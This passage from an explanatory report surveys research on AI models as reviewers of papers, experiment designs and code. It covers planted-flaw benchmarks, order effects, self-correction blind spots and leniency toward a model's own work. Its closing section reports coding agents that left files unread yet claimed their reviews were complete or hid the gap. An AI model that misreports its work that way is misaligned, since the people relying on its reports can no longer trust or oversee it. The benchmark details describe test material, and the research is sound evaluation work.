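Giving blatant errors the highest weights would therefore reward critics for finding what an ordinary reader would notice anyway. People most need a critic for flaws that are both damaging and hard to see. The labels also can't be compared across types of error, since Zubeldia and colleagues designed them to increase within each type but not to match between types. Weights of 1, 5 and 10 for subtle, clear and blatant errors would treat a changed citation and a typo with the same label as equally serious.

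A tester can grade a flaw's damage by asking how correcting it would affect the main claim. In the tutoring study, accounting for the extra teaching would leave the claim unsupported, so that flaw is decisive. Correcting a miscalculated average might shrink the app's apparent benefit from 5 points to 3, which would make the mistake major. Enlarging the chart labels would not change the claim.

The benchmark contains few flaws as damaging as the extra teaching. It covers errors that someone can locate and check objectively, but not missing controls or poorly designed experiments. A high score, even on the blatant errors, is weak evidence that a reviewer would notice an unfair comparison.

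### Severity depends on the purpose and on the expert

One criticism in the buried review of the tutoring study is that the app's price is missing. This is trivial if the study is only meant to test whether the app raises test scores, but it could be decisive for a school choosing between buying the app and hiring another teacher. Transius, a translation research centre in Geneva, points out that a punctuation error can likewise critically change the meaning of a sensitive passage but have no significant effect elsewhere. A tester therefore has to state what the work is for before grading its flaws.

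Experts disagree even when they know the purpose. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, report that linguists differ on an error's boundaries, type and severity. They attribute this to the ambiguity of language rather than a lack of skill. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites pairwise agreement between MQM raters of 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English.

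Some raters are also harsher than others. In the study by Freitag and colleagues, six professional translators assessed similar amounts of Chinese-to-English output from the same systems. The most lenient gave an average of 3.50 penalty points per passage, and the harshest gave 6.27.

One such disagreement can change the result of a small test. With weights of 10, 5 and 1, Reviewer A led by 60% to 40%. If another expert had graded the decisive flaw as major, each reviewer would have scored 50%. Lommel and colleagues say that trained linguists agree better over larger samples, so a weighted score based on many papers should be more reliable than one based on a few. Testers can have several experts grade the flaws independently before the test, then calculate a separate set of scores from each expert's grades. If different experts' grades put different reviewers ahead, the test hasn't shown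 which reviewer is better.

### Ranking comments or naming one flaw

Weighted detection uses the tester's judgment of how severe each flaw is and doesn't measure how severe the critic considers it. The buried review would still score 100%, because it mentions the only known flaw.

Scoring the order of the comments measures the critic's own judgement, and the tester only needs to know which flaws are more serious, not how many minor flaws equal a decisive one. However, Zubeldia and colleagues note that two of the models inside Skepthical don't necessarily list problems in order of importance, so they had another model read the paper, partly to help establish which problems mattered most.

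A limit on the number of comments is a compromise. Freitag and colleagues told their raters to mark at most the five most severe errors in each passage. This prevented huge penalties for long passages, but a passage with five major errors scored the same as one with eight.

The strictest version asks the critic for only the most serious flaw. This leaves no room for padding and helps an editor who has time to check only one thing. The writer of the direct review would name the extra teaching, while the writer of the buried review, judging by the order of the list, might say that the title is too long. The test is also much harder to pass, as the low scores for the first passage alone in FLAWS showed.

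Each paper provides only one right or wrong answer, so the score is imprecise. A critic that names the decisive flaw in 18 of 30 papers scores 60%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 77%. A correct answer could also count as a miss when a paper has two decisive flaws, or a natural flaw worse than the planted one. The question suits papers in which experts agree on one decisive flaw. For papers with several flaws of different sizes, separate detection rates for each class preserve more information than a ranking or a single weighted score.

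## When a model notices a flaw but its verdict does not change

A severity label records how serious the tester considers a flaw. The reviewer's own opinion of its seriousness should show in the verdict, which may be a score, a recommendation or a choice between two pieces of work. But a low score for a flawed study is weak evidence alone that the reviewer took the flaw seriously, because a harsh reviewer gives low scores to sound studies too.

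The removal test, also called a counterfactual test, isolates the effect of a flaw by giving the same reviewer a sound and a flawed version of the work. Any consistent difference between the reviews must come from the flaw.

Criticism that is the same for the sound and flawed versions of a study doesn't help an editor tell which one is flawed. Suppose half of the school studies an editor receives are sound and half have unequal teaching hours. If a reviewer objects to the comparison in 90% of both groups, a study that draws an objection still has a 50% chance of being flawed. If the reviewer objects to 90% of the flawed studies but only 10% of the sound ones, that chance is 90%.

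The tester should check separately whether the comments change and whether the verdict changes. If neither changes, the reviewer probably missed the flaw. If only the comments change, the reviewer noticed the flaw but gave it little weight.

The sound and flawed versions of the work also have to go to the same version of the model. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) tested twenty models on papers submitted to ICLR 2027. A later version of Claude Opus rated 52 percentage points fewer of the same papers good enough to accept than an earlier version did. For Gemini, the drop was 53 points. A tester who gave the sound papers to the older model and the flawed ones to the newer model would therefore see a large drop in acceptances that the flaws did not cause.

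### Reviews that hardly react

Dycke and Gurevych, whose automatic reviewers didn't react significantly to broken logic in their comments, tone or scores, treated a paper as a chain in which results support conclusions and conclusions support findings. GPT-4o-mini then broke one link at a time to make 391 flawed versions of 133 papers:

- **Findings.** A paper that had outperformed certain earlier systems now claimed to outperform all existing models.
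- **Conclusions.** A paper that had measured a 5% gain in accuracy now also claimed a gain of 7%, which no experiment supported.
- **Results.** A consistency score of 0.907 became 0.807, but the conclusion drawn from it stayed the same.

Another 540 versions had only harmless edits, and even those changed the reviews considerably. In a sample of 48 papers, reviews of the original and the harmlessly edited version shared between 27% and 57% of their statements, depending on the system.

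Dycke and Gurevych ranked the systems by the difference between the average effects of the flawed and the harmless edits, divided by the standard deviation of the harmless edits' effects. Averaged over comments, tone and score, the best real system reached 0.126, and GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt reached 0.078. An artificial reviewer that always reported the flaw and lowered its score reached 1.702.

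The result for comments is weaker than it looks because the researchers counted comments about the paper's logic without checking whether any of them identified the flaw. A reviewer that replaced a vague complaint about the logic with an exact one would have the same count. The artificial reviewer always added a comment, so it can't show whether the method would detect such a replacement. The result for scores doesn't have this problem.

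The 27% of planted errors that *ProReviewer* found came from 115 of these papers, so automatic reviewers do notice some of the broken logic. In a sample of 150 misses, the researchers found that some of the errors appeared in ProReviewer's reading notes but not in its finished review. They didn't compare the scores for sound and flawed versions, so we don't know whether naming an error affected the verdict.

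A short instruction can make a model find more errors. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral Large, on 165 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Asked for an ordinary review, they found 12.1% of the 145 errors planted in 55 of the papers. With one added sentence asking them to verify the paper's claims, they found 22.2%. The models must have been able to find some of the errors they missed in the ordinary review. Even with the added sentence, they still missed about 78% of the planted errors.

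The scores in this audit barely separated good papers from bad ones. These are averages on a ten-point scale, for reviews based on the text without the figures:

| Papers | Human reviewers | The two models |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rejections | 3.4 | 7.0 to 7.2 |
| Borderline | 5.4 | 7.0 to 7.2 |
| Clear acceptances | 6.8 | 7.0 to 7.2 |

When the models also received the figures, they found fewer errors but gave higher scores, up to an average of 8.1. Alharbi then had Qwen act as editor and decide which papers to accept. Qwen's decisions matched the conference's 60.6% of the time, exactly as often as a rule that accepted every paper with an average score of at least 6. Because the averages were above 7, that rule would accept nearly every paper.

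Alharbi compared the scores of different papers, not clean and altered copies of the same paper, so the audit is only indirect evidence of how a particular flaw affects a verdict. Both models were already old when the results appeared in August 2026.

### Wrong numbers and nearly the same score

Newer models mention far more of the flaws in the work they review. In *PaperAnchor*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) altered numbers in 60 recent papers and had Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 review them. Most changes were 2 to 4 points, such as an inflated accuracy figure. Each altered number contradicted the rest of the paper, so a reviewer could find it by comparing passages.

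When a paper had five wrong numbers, more than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of them. Only about one in ten reviews of the unaltered papers contained the same values by coincidence. But the five errors lowered a paper's score by less than 3.5 points on the 100-point scale. For Haiku and Sonnet, the scores from two reviews of the same unaltered paper by the same model typically differed by more than that. Opus's scores varied less, and the errors lowered them by about one point more than their usual variation.

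The researchers searched each review's summary as well as its weaknesses and questions, so a review that repeated a false result in its summary without noticing the error would still count as having noticed it. The true share of reviews that noticed an error may therefore be lower than nine in ten.

In a pilot experiment, models compared the clean and altered versions of a paper and preferred the clean one in 88% to 94% of pairs. In their explanations, they mentioned differences between the versions and checks of the arithmetic. The models could tell which version was better, but this hardly affected their scores when they saw only one.

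Part of the problem is that the scores barely responded to anything. Removing the experiments and every table lowered Opus's score by about 6 points and Sonnet's by about 2.5, and didn't lower Haiku's. Nguyen and Bagci had decided in advance to treat a reviewer's scores as informative only if this removal lowered them by at least 10 points, and none of the three models met that standard.

This matters when one model revises a paper to satisfy another. In a separate experiment, Sonnet revised 24 papers, each with up to six planted errors. Without a check on the numbers, an average of 3.08 errors per paper remained. When software recomputed the numbers after every edit and reported the wrong ones, none remained. Yet both sets of revised papers averaged 27.0 in a fresh review, so keeping only the higher-scoring revisions would do little to get the numbers corrected.

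But a model's verdict can depend heavily on what a critique contains. When Guo swapped critiques between the older and newer versions of Claude Opus, with the scores removed, the newer version's critiques alone lowered the share of papers judged acceptable by 35 percentage points. Rewritten to keep the technical points but not the evaluative wording, they still lowered it by 24 points. So the tone seems to account for some of the effect, but the technical points have a large effect of their own.

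### Choosing between two experiment designs

Asking a reviewer to choose the better of two versions avoids the difficulties of scoring. Ebadian and colleagues used this method in *Tampered ML*, a set of 1,858 pairs of experiment designs released in October 2026.

They started from papers that leading machine-learning conferences had selected for special presentation. A language model extracted the facts of one experiment and turned them into a proposal of about 1,050 words. It then planned a flaw and edited a copy of the proposal to introduce it. The median edit changed 2% of the text, or about twenty words. Other checks by language models removed pairs in which:

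- the original proposal didn't match the paper;
- the edit wouldn't change the experiment that someone would run;
- a reader couldn't detect the flaw without the paper;
- the wording gave away which proposal had been edited.

Finally, the researchers removed pairs that a group of models found easy. As in FLAWS, this makes the scores lower than they would be on an unfiltered set.

Each model judged every pair twice, once with the sound design first and once with the flawed design first. It got credit only if it chose the sound design both times. Random guessing would score 25%, and always choosing the first design would score 0%.

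Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 did best, at about 78% to 79%. Fable 5 declined to judge 7.8% of the pairs, and its score uses Opus 5's answers for those. Counting those refusals as errors would lower its score to 73.5%. More reasoning helped every model whose amount of reasoning the researchers could adjust, but with diminishing returns. Opus 5 at its lowest reasoning setting did at least as well as most other models at their highest.

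The order of the designs had a large effect on some models. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in 66% of individual presentations but in both orders for only 43% of pairs. It must have changed its choice in about 46% of pairs, because a pair with one correct answer counts as half correct in the first figure and as incorrect in the second. When a model was right in only one order, the sound design often came first in that order.

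The order of the two designs affected some models even when they chose correctly both times. Several, especially the Opus models, reasoned for longer and reported less confidence when the sound design came second. The longer reasoning can't fully explain the lower confidence, because these models also reasoned for longer on pairs where their confidence stayed the same. Ebadian and colleagues suggest that reading the flawed design first may distort how a model judges the sound one, but they have no clear explanation.

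Scoring each design alone removes order effects but makes the task harder. On 1,000 of the pairs, the researchers had models rate each design from 0 to 100 three times and compared the averages. Opus 5 gave the sound design the higher score in 68.8% of pairs, counting ties as half, where chance would give 50%. Every model did 4 to 19 percentage points worse than in the direct comparison. Reviewers usually see one design without a sound version to compare it to, so the lower figures better indicate how a model would do in practice.

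### Why models choose the flawed design

A model that chose correctly in only one order might have guessed. To check, Ebadian and colleagues gave another model the explanation for the correct choice and a description of the planted flaw. Under a strict matching rule, 85.5% of the 19 models' explanations identified the flaw and why it mattered, including 92% of those from Opus 4.6. In 801 pairs, then, Opus 4.6 explained what was wrong with the flawed design in one order and chose that design in the other.

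The researchers didn't measure how often models mentioned the flaw when the models chose wrongly. But they read the reasoning behind wrong choices and found that models often named the right problem and then discounted it in several recurring ways.

A model may notice a flaw without changing its verdict because it mistakes detail for rigour. In one pair of experiment designs, the edited design leaked information that the system under test shouldn't have received. The model noticed the leak, called it minor, and preferred that design because it disclosed the leak while the other left its procedure unspecified. Disclosing a flaw helps readers find it but doesn't remove it from the experiment.

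A model may also accept common practice as proof of validity. One model preferred a flawed design partly because it followed the usual approach in its field. But an approach's being common is not evidence that it can answer this experiment's question.

A model could easily make both mistakes with the tutoring study. Suppose the flawed version says that the app group "received two additional hours of teaching a week under the school's standard support programme", and the sound version says only that the groups had equal teaching hours. The flawed version is more detailed and sounds more official, but the two additional hours ruin the comparison.

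Models also criticised both designs without identifying which problem was decisive, so a missing detail in one and a biased comparison in the other each counted as one fault. The tester's severity weights can't correct this because the model chooses before anyone applies them.

Sometimes a model contradicted itself. One flawed design left failed cases out of a win rate calculation. The model called this a red flag when the sound design came first, but said it solved the problem perfectly when the sound design came second.

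Ebadian and colleagues don't report how often each mistake occurred, so we can't tell which ones account for most of the wrong choices.

### Telling the model that one design is flawed

If models notice flaws but underrate them, it should help to tell them that a flaw is there. Ebadian and colleagues tried this on 896 difficult pairs, after leaving out those that GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had all solved. They changed the prompt in four ways:

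1. They said that one design contained a deliberate flaw and asked which one.
2. They also named the type of flaw, such as a confounded comparison.
3. They supplied critiques of both designs, sorted by severity, without revealing that either design had been altered.
4. They combined all of this help.

Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both improved when they were told that one design was flawed, and improved most when they were also told the type of flaw. The sorted critiques helped too, especially for Opus 4.7. Opus did best with all the help combined, while Gemini improved no further once it was told the type of flaw.

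Ebadian and colleagues take this as support for the view that models often recognise a problem but don't give it enough weight. Information that one design has a serious planted flaw makes the weighing easier, because the model no longer has to decide whether a biased comparison matters more than a missing detail.

The experiment doesn't fully separate noticing from weighing. Naming the type of flaw also shows the model where to look, and the large gain from it suggests that the models had overlooked some flaws. The sorted critiques can help with both, by pointing out a problem and indicating how serious it is. A cleaner test would draw the model's attention to the edited passage without calling it a flaw. If the model still chose the flawed design, it would be weighing the difference badly.

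Users also can't copy the most helpful prompts, because someone comparing two real designs doesn't know whether exactly one is flawed, or what type of flaw it has. If both designs are sound, telling a model that there is a flaw might only produce a false alarm. The researchers didn't test such pairs.

### When an unchanged verdict is reasonable

Some of the planted flaws are open to dispute. Ebadian and colleagues had people with graduate training in machine learning check 210 pairs. The checkers first chose the better design without knowing which one had been edited, then learned the intended flaw and judged whether it was real and consequential. They accepted 166. The sample overrepresented difficult pairs, and after correcting for that, the researchers estimate that 86% of the full set is valid (95% confidence interval: 81% to 91%).

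For most of the rejected pairs, the checkers agreed that the edit changed the experiment but did not agree that it made the experiment clearly worse. One checker wrote, "I think both are valid choices, and probably both should be reported." A perfect reviewer who guessed on the invalid pairs would score about 90%, so the best models' scores of 78% to 79% are closer to the maximum than they appear.

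Disputable pairs were also more common among the apparent failures. The checkers accepted 93% of the pairs that GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had all solved, but only 66% of those that all three had failed. About a third of the shared failures may therefore be reasonable disagreements. That still leaves roughly 190 pairs in the full set where all three models failed to prefer the better design.

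The 86% could be too high, because the checkers gave their final judgement after reading the researchers' explanation of the flaw. At first, they preferred the edited design in 73 of the 210 pairs. After reading the explanation, they accepted the flaw as real in 46 of those 73. They may have recognised a flaw they had missed or underrated, as the models did when they received help, or they may have deferred to the researchers. Only one person checked each pair, so there is no second opinion to settle which happened.

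The edits in Dycke and Gurevych's study raised similar doubts. Their annotators judged that 90.2% of the edits made the paper less sound, but agreed only weakly on this question (0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement). For example, they disagreed about whether adding the word "significant" to a claim was enough to damage the paper.

A flaw can be tolerable even when everyone agrees it exists. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) compares an automatic score for papers with the decisions of human reviewers. It describes papers that scored low because of real faults, such as an overstated theoretical claim, but were accepted by a conference for oral presentation. Human reviewers had often raised the same faults and forgiven them because the papers contributed so much. The model that scored the papers identified the flaws correctly but gave them too much weight.

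The small drops in the Nguyen and Bagci experiment may be partly reasonable for the same reason. A wrong number in a sentence is easy to correct when the rest of the paper still gives the right value, and few editors would reject a paper over it. But this doesn't justify Haiku's scores for the papers without experiments or tables, which didn't fall at all.

To reduce these disputes, the experts who grade each flaw's severity before a test can also say how much the flaw should lower the score, or which version a competent reviewer should choose. An unchanged verdict would then count as a failure only when the experts agree that the flaw should have changed it.

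## Whether models criticise their own work as well as the work of others

Most of the reviewers discussed so far were judging work they hadn't written. Suppose instead that a model writes the tutoring study, then misses the extra teaching when a user asks it to look for problems. There are three possible explanations:

- The model can't recognise the flaw, whoever wrote the study.
- It recognises the flaw but doesn't mention it.
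- It would recognise the flaw in someone else's study but not in its own.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the model can't work out why unequal teaching matters, the study needs a more capable reviewer. If it detects the problem but doesn't mention it, a different prompt or different training might fix that. If it overlooks flaws only in its own work, pasting the study into a new conversation might be enough.

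### Judging an answer and naming its flaw

Saunders and colleagues looked for flaws that a model recognises but doesn't state. They trained one model to write answers (generating), give a yes-or-no judgement on whether an answer has a flaw (discriminating), and write criticisms that name a flaw (critiquing). Because the same model learned all three, anything it knew while judging an answer should also have been available while criticising it. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting.

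A yes-or-no judgement and a written criticism can't be compared directly, so the researchers measured how much each one helped in choosing between answers:

1. For generating, they took a single answer and measured its quality.
2. For discriminating, the model wrote two answers, and they kept the one that it considered less likely to be flawed.
3. For critiquing, the model wrote two answers and criticised both. People judged whether each criticism was valid and how serious the flaw was, and the researchers kept the answer that came out better.

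Suppose 60% of a model's answers are flawless. Always choosing the better of two answers would give a flawless one 84% of the time (1 − 0.4²). If choosing by the model's yes-or-no judgements gives a flawless answer 76% of the time, and choosing by its criticisms does so 70% of the time, the gap between discriminating and critiquing is 6 percentage points. The judgements would then contain some information about quality that the criticisms leave out.

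Saunders and colleagues found that models' criticisms of their own summaries were less useful than their yes-or-no judgements. Larger models criticised their own summaries better, even though those summaries were harder to fault, but their judgements improved too, so the gap stayed about the same. There was also a gap on a logic puzzle, but on six-digit addition and reading-comprehension questions the criticisms were more useful than the judgements.

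A gap doesn't prove that the model has identified a specific flaw and left it out of its critique. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might judge a summary correctly by recognising the style of a writer whose summaries are often weak, without identifying what is wrong with this one. Guessing can also raise the model's critiquing score, because people discard the invalid criticisms. These results are from 2022, for models trained only to imitate human examples, so they are weak evidence of the size of the gap today.

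### Self-critiques as help for people

Even an incomplete critique can help someone who would otherwise have none. Saunders and colleagues tested this with summaries written by the model, by people doing their best, and by people who deliberately included a flaw that was hard to spot. Other people then listed all the flaws they could find, either unaided or with up to eight criticisms from the model.

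The writers of the misleading summaries had recorded the flaws they introduced, and they checked whether readers found them. Readers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% of the time without it (standard error 5 points for each). The writers judged about the same share of criticisms valid in both groups, 71% with help and 73% without, so readers weren't just accepting whatever the model suggested.

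People wrote the misleading summaries, so those results concern criticism of others' work. The results on the model's own summaries are the relevant ones for self-critique. Readers found something to criticise in 54% of these summaries when working alone and in 78% when they had the model's criticisms. The model could therefore point out flaws in its own writing that readers had missed, although the largest increase across the experiment was in minor criticisms.

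### The same error in two places

A tester can find out whether models overlook errors only in their own work by keeping the error the same and changing who appears to have made it. Tsui (2025) did this in *Self-Correction Bench* with 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering. In one version of a simple test, the user asks for 1 + 1, Tsui inserts "The answer is 3" at the start of the model's reply, and the model continues from there. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model writes a new reply.

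The benchmark has 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 school maths problems with an inserted reasoning error, and 448 harder problems with errors taken from real model solutions. The blind spot compares how often the model still reaches the right answer in the two versions:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model that recovers from 60% of the errors in the user's message but only 20% of those in its own reply has a blind spot of 67%, because its recovery rate is two-thirds lower for its own errors. The average blind spot for the 14 models was 64.5%. Two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%.

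Adding the word "Wait" after the inserted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B recovered from 11.7% of the errors in its own reply. Adding "Wait" raised this to 86.8%, about the same as with reasoning mode on (84.3%), so the model was already capable of correcting most of these errors. Reasoning models, which often write "Wait" without prompting, had little or no blind spot.

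Tsui traces the problem to training. In five common collections of training examples for ordinary models, the typical example contains no words like "Wait" or "However". In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. When Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections, its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. Most of these examples were not about maths, yet the model became better at correcting maths errors, so it probably learned a general habit of correction.

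Tsui also directly changed the internal activity of two small models. The average difference in activity between the two versions of the test gives a direction that represents whose turn the error is in. Shifting the activity along this direction, towards the user's side, made the models correct more of the errors in their own replies, while a random shift of the same size generally didn't. "Wait" hardly moved the activity in this direction, so it seems to work in some other way.

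These results are limited evidence about self-critique, because nobody asked the models to check anything. A wrong answer in a user's message calls for a response, but after a wrong answer in its own reply, a model can stop because the task looks finished. The blind spot therefore partly measures whether a model starts checking without being asked. Every item also contains an error, so the scores can't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

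### Whether an inserted error counts as the model's own

An error that a tester inserts may be one the model would never make, such as claiming that 1 + 1 is 3, so the model can easily recognise it once it checks. But when a model makes a real mistake, the misunderstanding that caused it may also keep the model from recognising it.

Tsui therefore ran a separate check on mathematical and factual errors that models had actually made. The models had not corrected these errors in their own replies, so their accuracy there was zero by definition and the formula would be uninformative. Tsui instead moved the errors into the user's message, where the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them.

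This figure is a lower bound on the errors that a model could have recognised, because a model may also fail to use what it knows when the error comes from a user. But it is far lower than the 64.5% might suggest. Roughly nine in ten of the models' real errors remained uncorrected when they were attributed to a user, and for many of these the most likely explanation is that the model lacked the knowledge to correct them. Some of the successful corrections may also be luck, since a second attempt at a problem sometimes works regardless of who made the first.

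In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 wrote patches (proposed changes to a program) for real software problems and rated how likely each was to be correct. It gave the rating in the same reply as the patch, in its next reply, or in a new conversation where the user presented the patch. The researchers measured how well the ratings separated patches that passed the project's tests from those that failed, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

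GPT-5 scored 0.99 at telling correct patches from wrong ones when it rated them in a new conversation, 0.92 when it rated them in the reply after it wrote them, and 0.89 when it rated them in the same reply. The score fell because its ratings of wrong patches rose more than its ratings of correct ones. The layout of the conversation can't be the whole reason, because Claude Sonnet 4 still scored 0.99 when the researchers presented GPT-5's patches as Claude's own earlier replies. The leniency appeared when the model rated work it had actually produced.

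Khullar and colleagues found similar leniency in ten models from 2024 and 2025, though not for every model on every task. In one test with insecure patches, models were five times as likely to approve a patch when it appeared as their own work in the conversation. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code it was rating usually changed the rating by less than half a point on a ten-point scale. More reasoning didn't reliably reduce the leniency.

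Inserted errors were enough to produce a large blind spot in Tsui's test, while in the coding test the leniency mostly disappeared when the work came from another model. This apparent disagreement probably arises because Khullar and colleagues always asked for a rating, so the model never had to start checking unprompted. Inserted errors are a reasonable way to test whether a model interrupts itself, but they don't work well for testing whether it overrates its own work.

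The score of 0.99 shows that GPT-5 could recognise its failed patches in a new conversation, but these patches failed the project's ordinary tests, and many may have been obviously wrong.

### A mathematical account of the blind spot

In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) try to derive the blind spot from how a model produces text. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state and combine the effects of all the following steps into one matrix. When this matrix acts on the disturbance repeatedly, the disturbance dies out if the matrix's spectral radius, ρ, is below 1 and can grow if ρ is above 1.

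They make two main claims. One is that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1, because an error that doesn't fade carries the model's later judgement along with it. The other concerns words like "Wait". If κ measures how strongly a word disturbs the internal state, on a scale from 0 to 1, the word is supposed to trigger a correction exactly when

κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

This condition is useless in the cases it is meant for. When ρ is 1, the right-hand side is 0, and when ρ is 2, it is −1/3. Any word with any effect would then trigger a correction, yet Tsui found that "But" and "However" work less well than "Wait". When ρ is below 1, the condition sets a limit, but according to the other claim such a model has no blind spot to remove. The proof is also faulty, because it derives that κ must be smaller than the limit and then concludes that κ must be larger.

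The theory doesn't fit Tsui's experiment either. It treats a user's error as ordinary text and the model's own error as a disturbance in the internal state, but Tsui inserted both errors as ordinary text. Petrova and Vejsiu report that their predictions match measured blind spots to within about 3.2%, but that doesn't make the proof valid. Tsui's explanation has better support, because changing the training data changed the behaviour.

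### A new conversation or a different model

If a model is lenient towards its own work, a user can start a new conversation or ask another company's model. Song compared both options on Claude Opus 4.6's 30 pieces of work with their 150 planted errors. There were ten ways of reviewing the work and 90 review sessions for each, or 900 in total. These are the main results, leaving out failed sessions and one run with unreliable records:

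| Reviewer | Detection rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, same conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, second review in the same conversation | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, new conversation | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |

(The other companies' models saw only the finished work, as Claude did in a new conversation.)

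Claude's F1 was only 1.5 points higher when it reviewed its work in a new conversation, a difference that could easily be chance. None of the other companies' models differed significantly from Claude in a new conversation, and the small Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Claude did when reviewing its own work in the original conversation. The only significant difference was that a second review in the same conversation did worse.

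Combining reviewers looked more promising. In one run, Claude in a new conversation found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two separate Claude reviews together found 64 (42.7%). But on the 29 items where both comparisons were possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, which wasn't a significant difference. The benefit may come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one.

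The 14-point advantage of mixed pairs over pairs of Claude reviews is also uncertain. A program matched the comments to the errors partly by comparing keywords with descriptions in Korean. In the run behind these figures, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, so the program may have missed some of the errors Claude found. Other combinations of runs gave 44.7% to 56.7% for mixed pairs and 30.0% to 42.7% for pairs of Claude reviews.

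A more basic problem is that Claude planted the errors in separate sessions after writing the work, and recorded the correct version of each one, so none came from ignorance. The main argument for using a different model is that it may know something the writer doesn't. This experiment can hardly test that argument, so it may well underestimate the value of a different reviewer.

Using another model as the reviewer also introduces new errors. By a rough keyword count, 9.4% of the false alarms from the other companies' models came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, most often a claim that a feature or tool didn't exist. The best reviewer may also depend on the type of work. Claude in a new conversation had an F1 of 40.7% on programs, compared with 29.8% for GPT-5.4, but on tutorials GPT-5.4 scored 40.7% and Claude 24.5%. Song didn't test these differences for significance.

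### Wrong patches that pass the tests

A separate reviewer can still miss a lot. For *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) collected patches that coding agents had written for the web framework Django. All the patches passed a standard benchmark's tests, but some failed a stricter set. Reviewers most need to catch the patches that failed, because the standard tests missed them.

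Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 patches, 55 wrong and 35 correct. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering, for a total of 810 reviews. The reviewers could read the code and run their own tests, but had no information about who wrote the patches. Leniency towards work from earlier in the same conversation therefore can't explain their misses.

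| Model | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% |

Opus rejected only 2 of the 35 correct patches at each setting, but at high effort it still accepted nearly half of the wrong ones. If one patch in six is wrong, using Opus at high effort as a reviewer would raise the share of accepted patches that are correct from 83.3% to 91.2%.

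More effort didn't always help. Opus caught only one more wrong patch at high effort than at medium. Haiku caught eight more at medium effort than at low, but also rejected five more correct ones. Combining models could help a little. Opus at medium effort rejected 29 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort rejected 27, and together they rejected 34 different ones.

Shen and colleagues also had language models classify what each review of a wrong patch said. Of the 495 reviews, 257 (52%) named the defect that made the patch wrong, but only 41% rejected the patch. Of the 290 reviews that accepted a patch, 111 had named the defect, as had 146 of the rejections. Saunders and colleagues found the opposite pattern for summaries, where models could judge a summary to be flawed without being able to name a flaw.

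Some of those approvals may be right. A model checked the original problem reports and judged that, for 32 of the 55 patches counted as wrong, the report didn't require what the stricter test demanded. Without those 32, the study no longer shows a reliable benefit from more effort for any of the three models.

Knowing the official fix didn't seem to help Opus spot wrong patches. Opus could reproduce many of these fixes from the problem reports alone, presumably because it had seen them in training. When a review relied on a remembered fix, Opus accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% otherwise. It may have accepted patches because they resembled the fix it remembered, or the problems it remembered may have been harder to review.

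### What agents disclose about finished work

When a coding agent finishes a task, it usually writes a report for the person who assigned it. The reader depends on the agent to mention any defects it knows about. Agents can't disclose defects they haven't noticed, and they seem to miss many.

In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents built software features over several stages, and hidden tests checked each stage. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent did not notice the earlier error. The agents' own tests did little to reveal failures. When the last of these tests passed, the work passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.4% over all stages.

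*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) tested 11 models on tasks from 35 open-source projects. They solved 60.7% of the tasks as described, but only 14.8% when the solution also had to avoid defects that the description didn't mention. The projects' maintainers had eventually found and fixed these defects, so the test relies on hindsight. It also doesn't penalise code full of unnecessary precautions.

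To study disclosure itself, a tester needs a shortcoming that the agent can plainly see. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) used unfinished reviews. They asked agents running on 12 models to review a set of files and explain how they had chosen what to cover. The record of each session showed which files the agent had opened, and a file counted as opened if even one distinctive line from it appeared there.

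In 67.9% of the 1,140 sessions, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In those incomplete reviews, the agent claimed the review was complete 52.8% of the time, didn't mention the gap 27.5% of the time, and admitted it 19.6% of the time. Every model misled the reader in most of its incomplete reviews, from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. OpenAI had earlier rewarded a model for admitting failure on impossible tasks, but its GPT-5.6 models still misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

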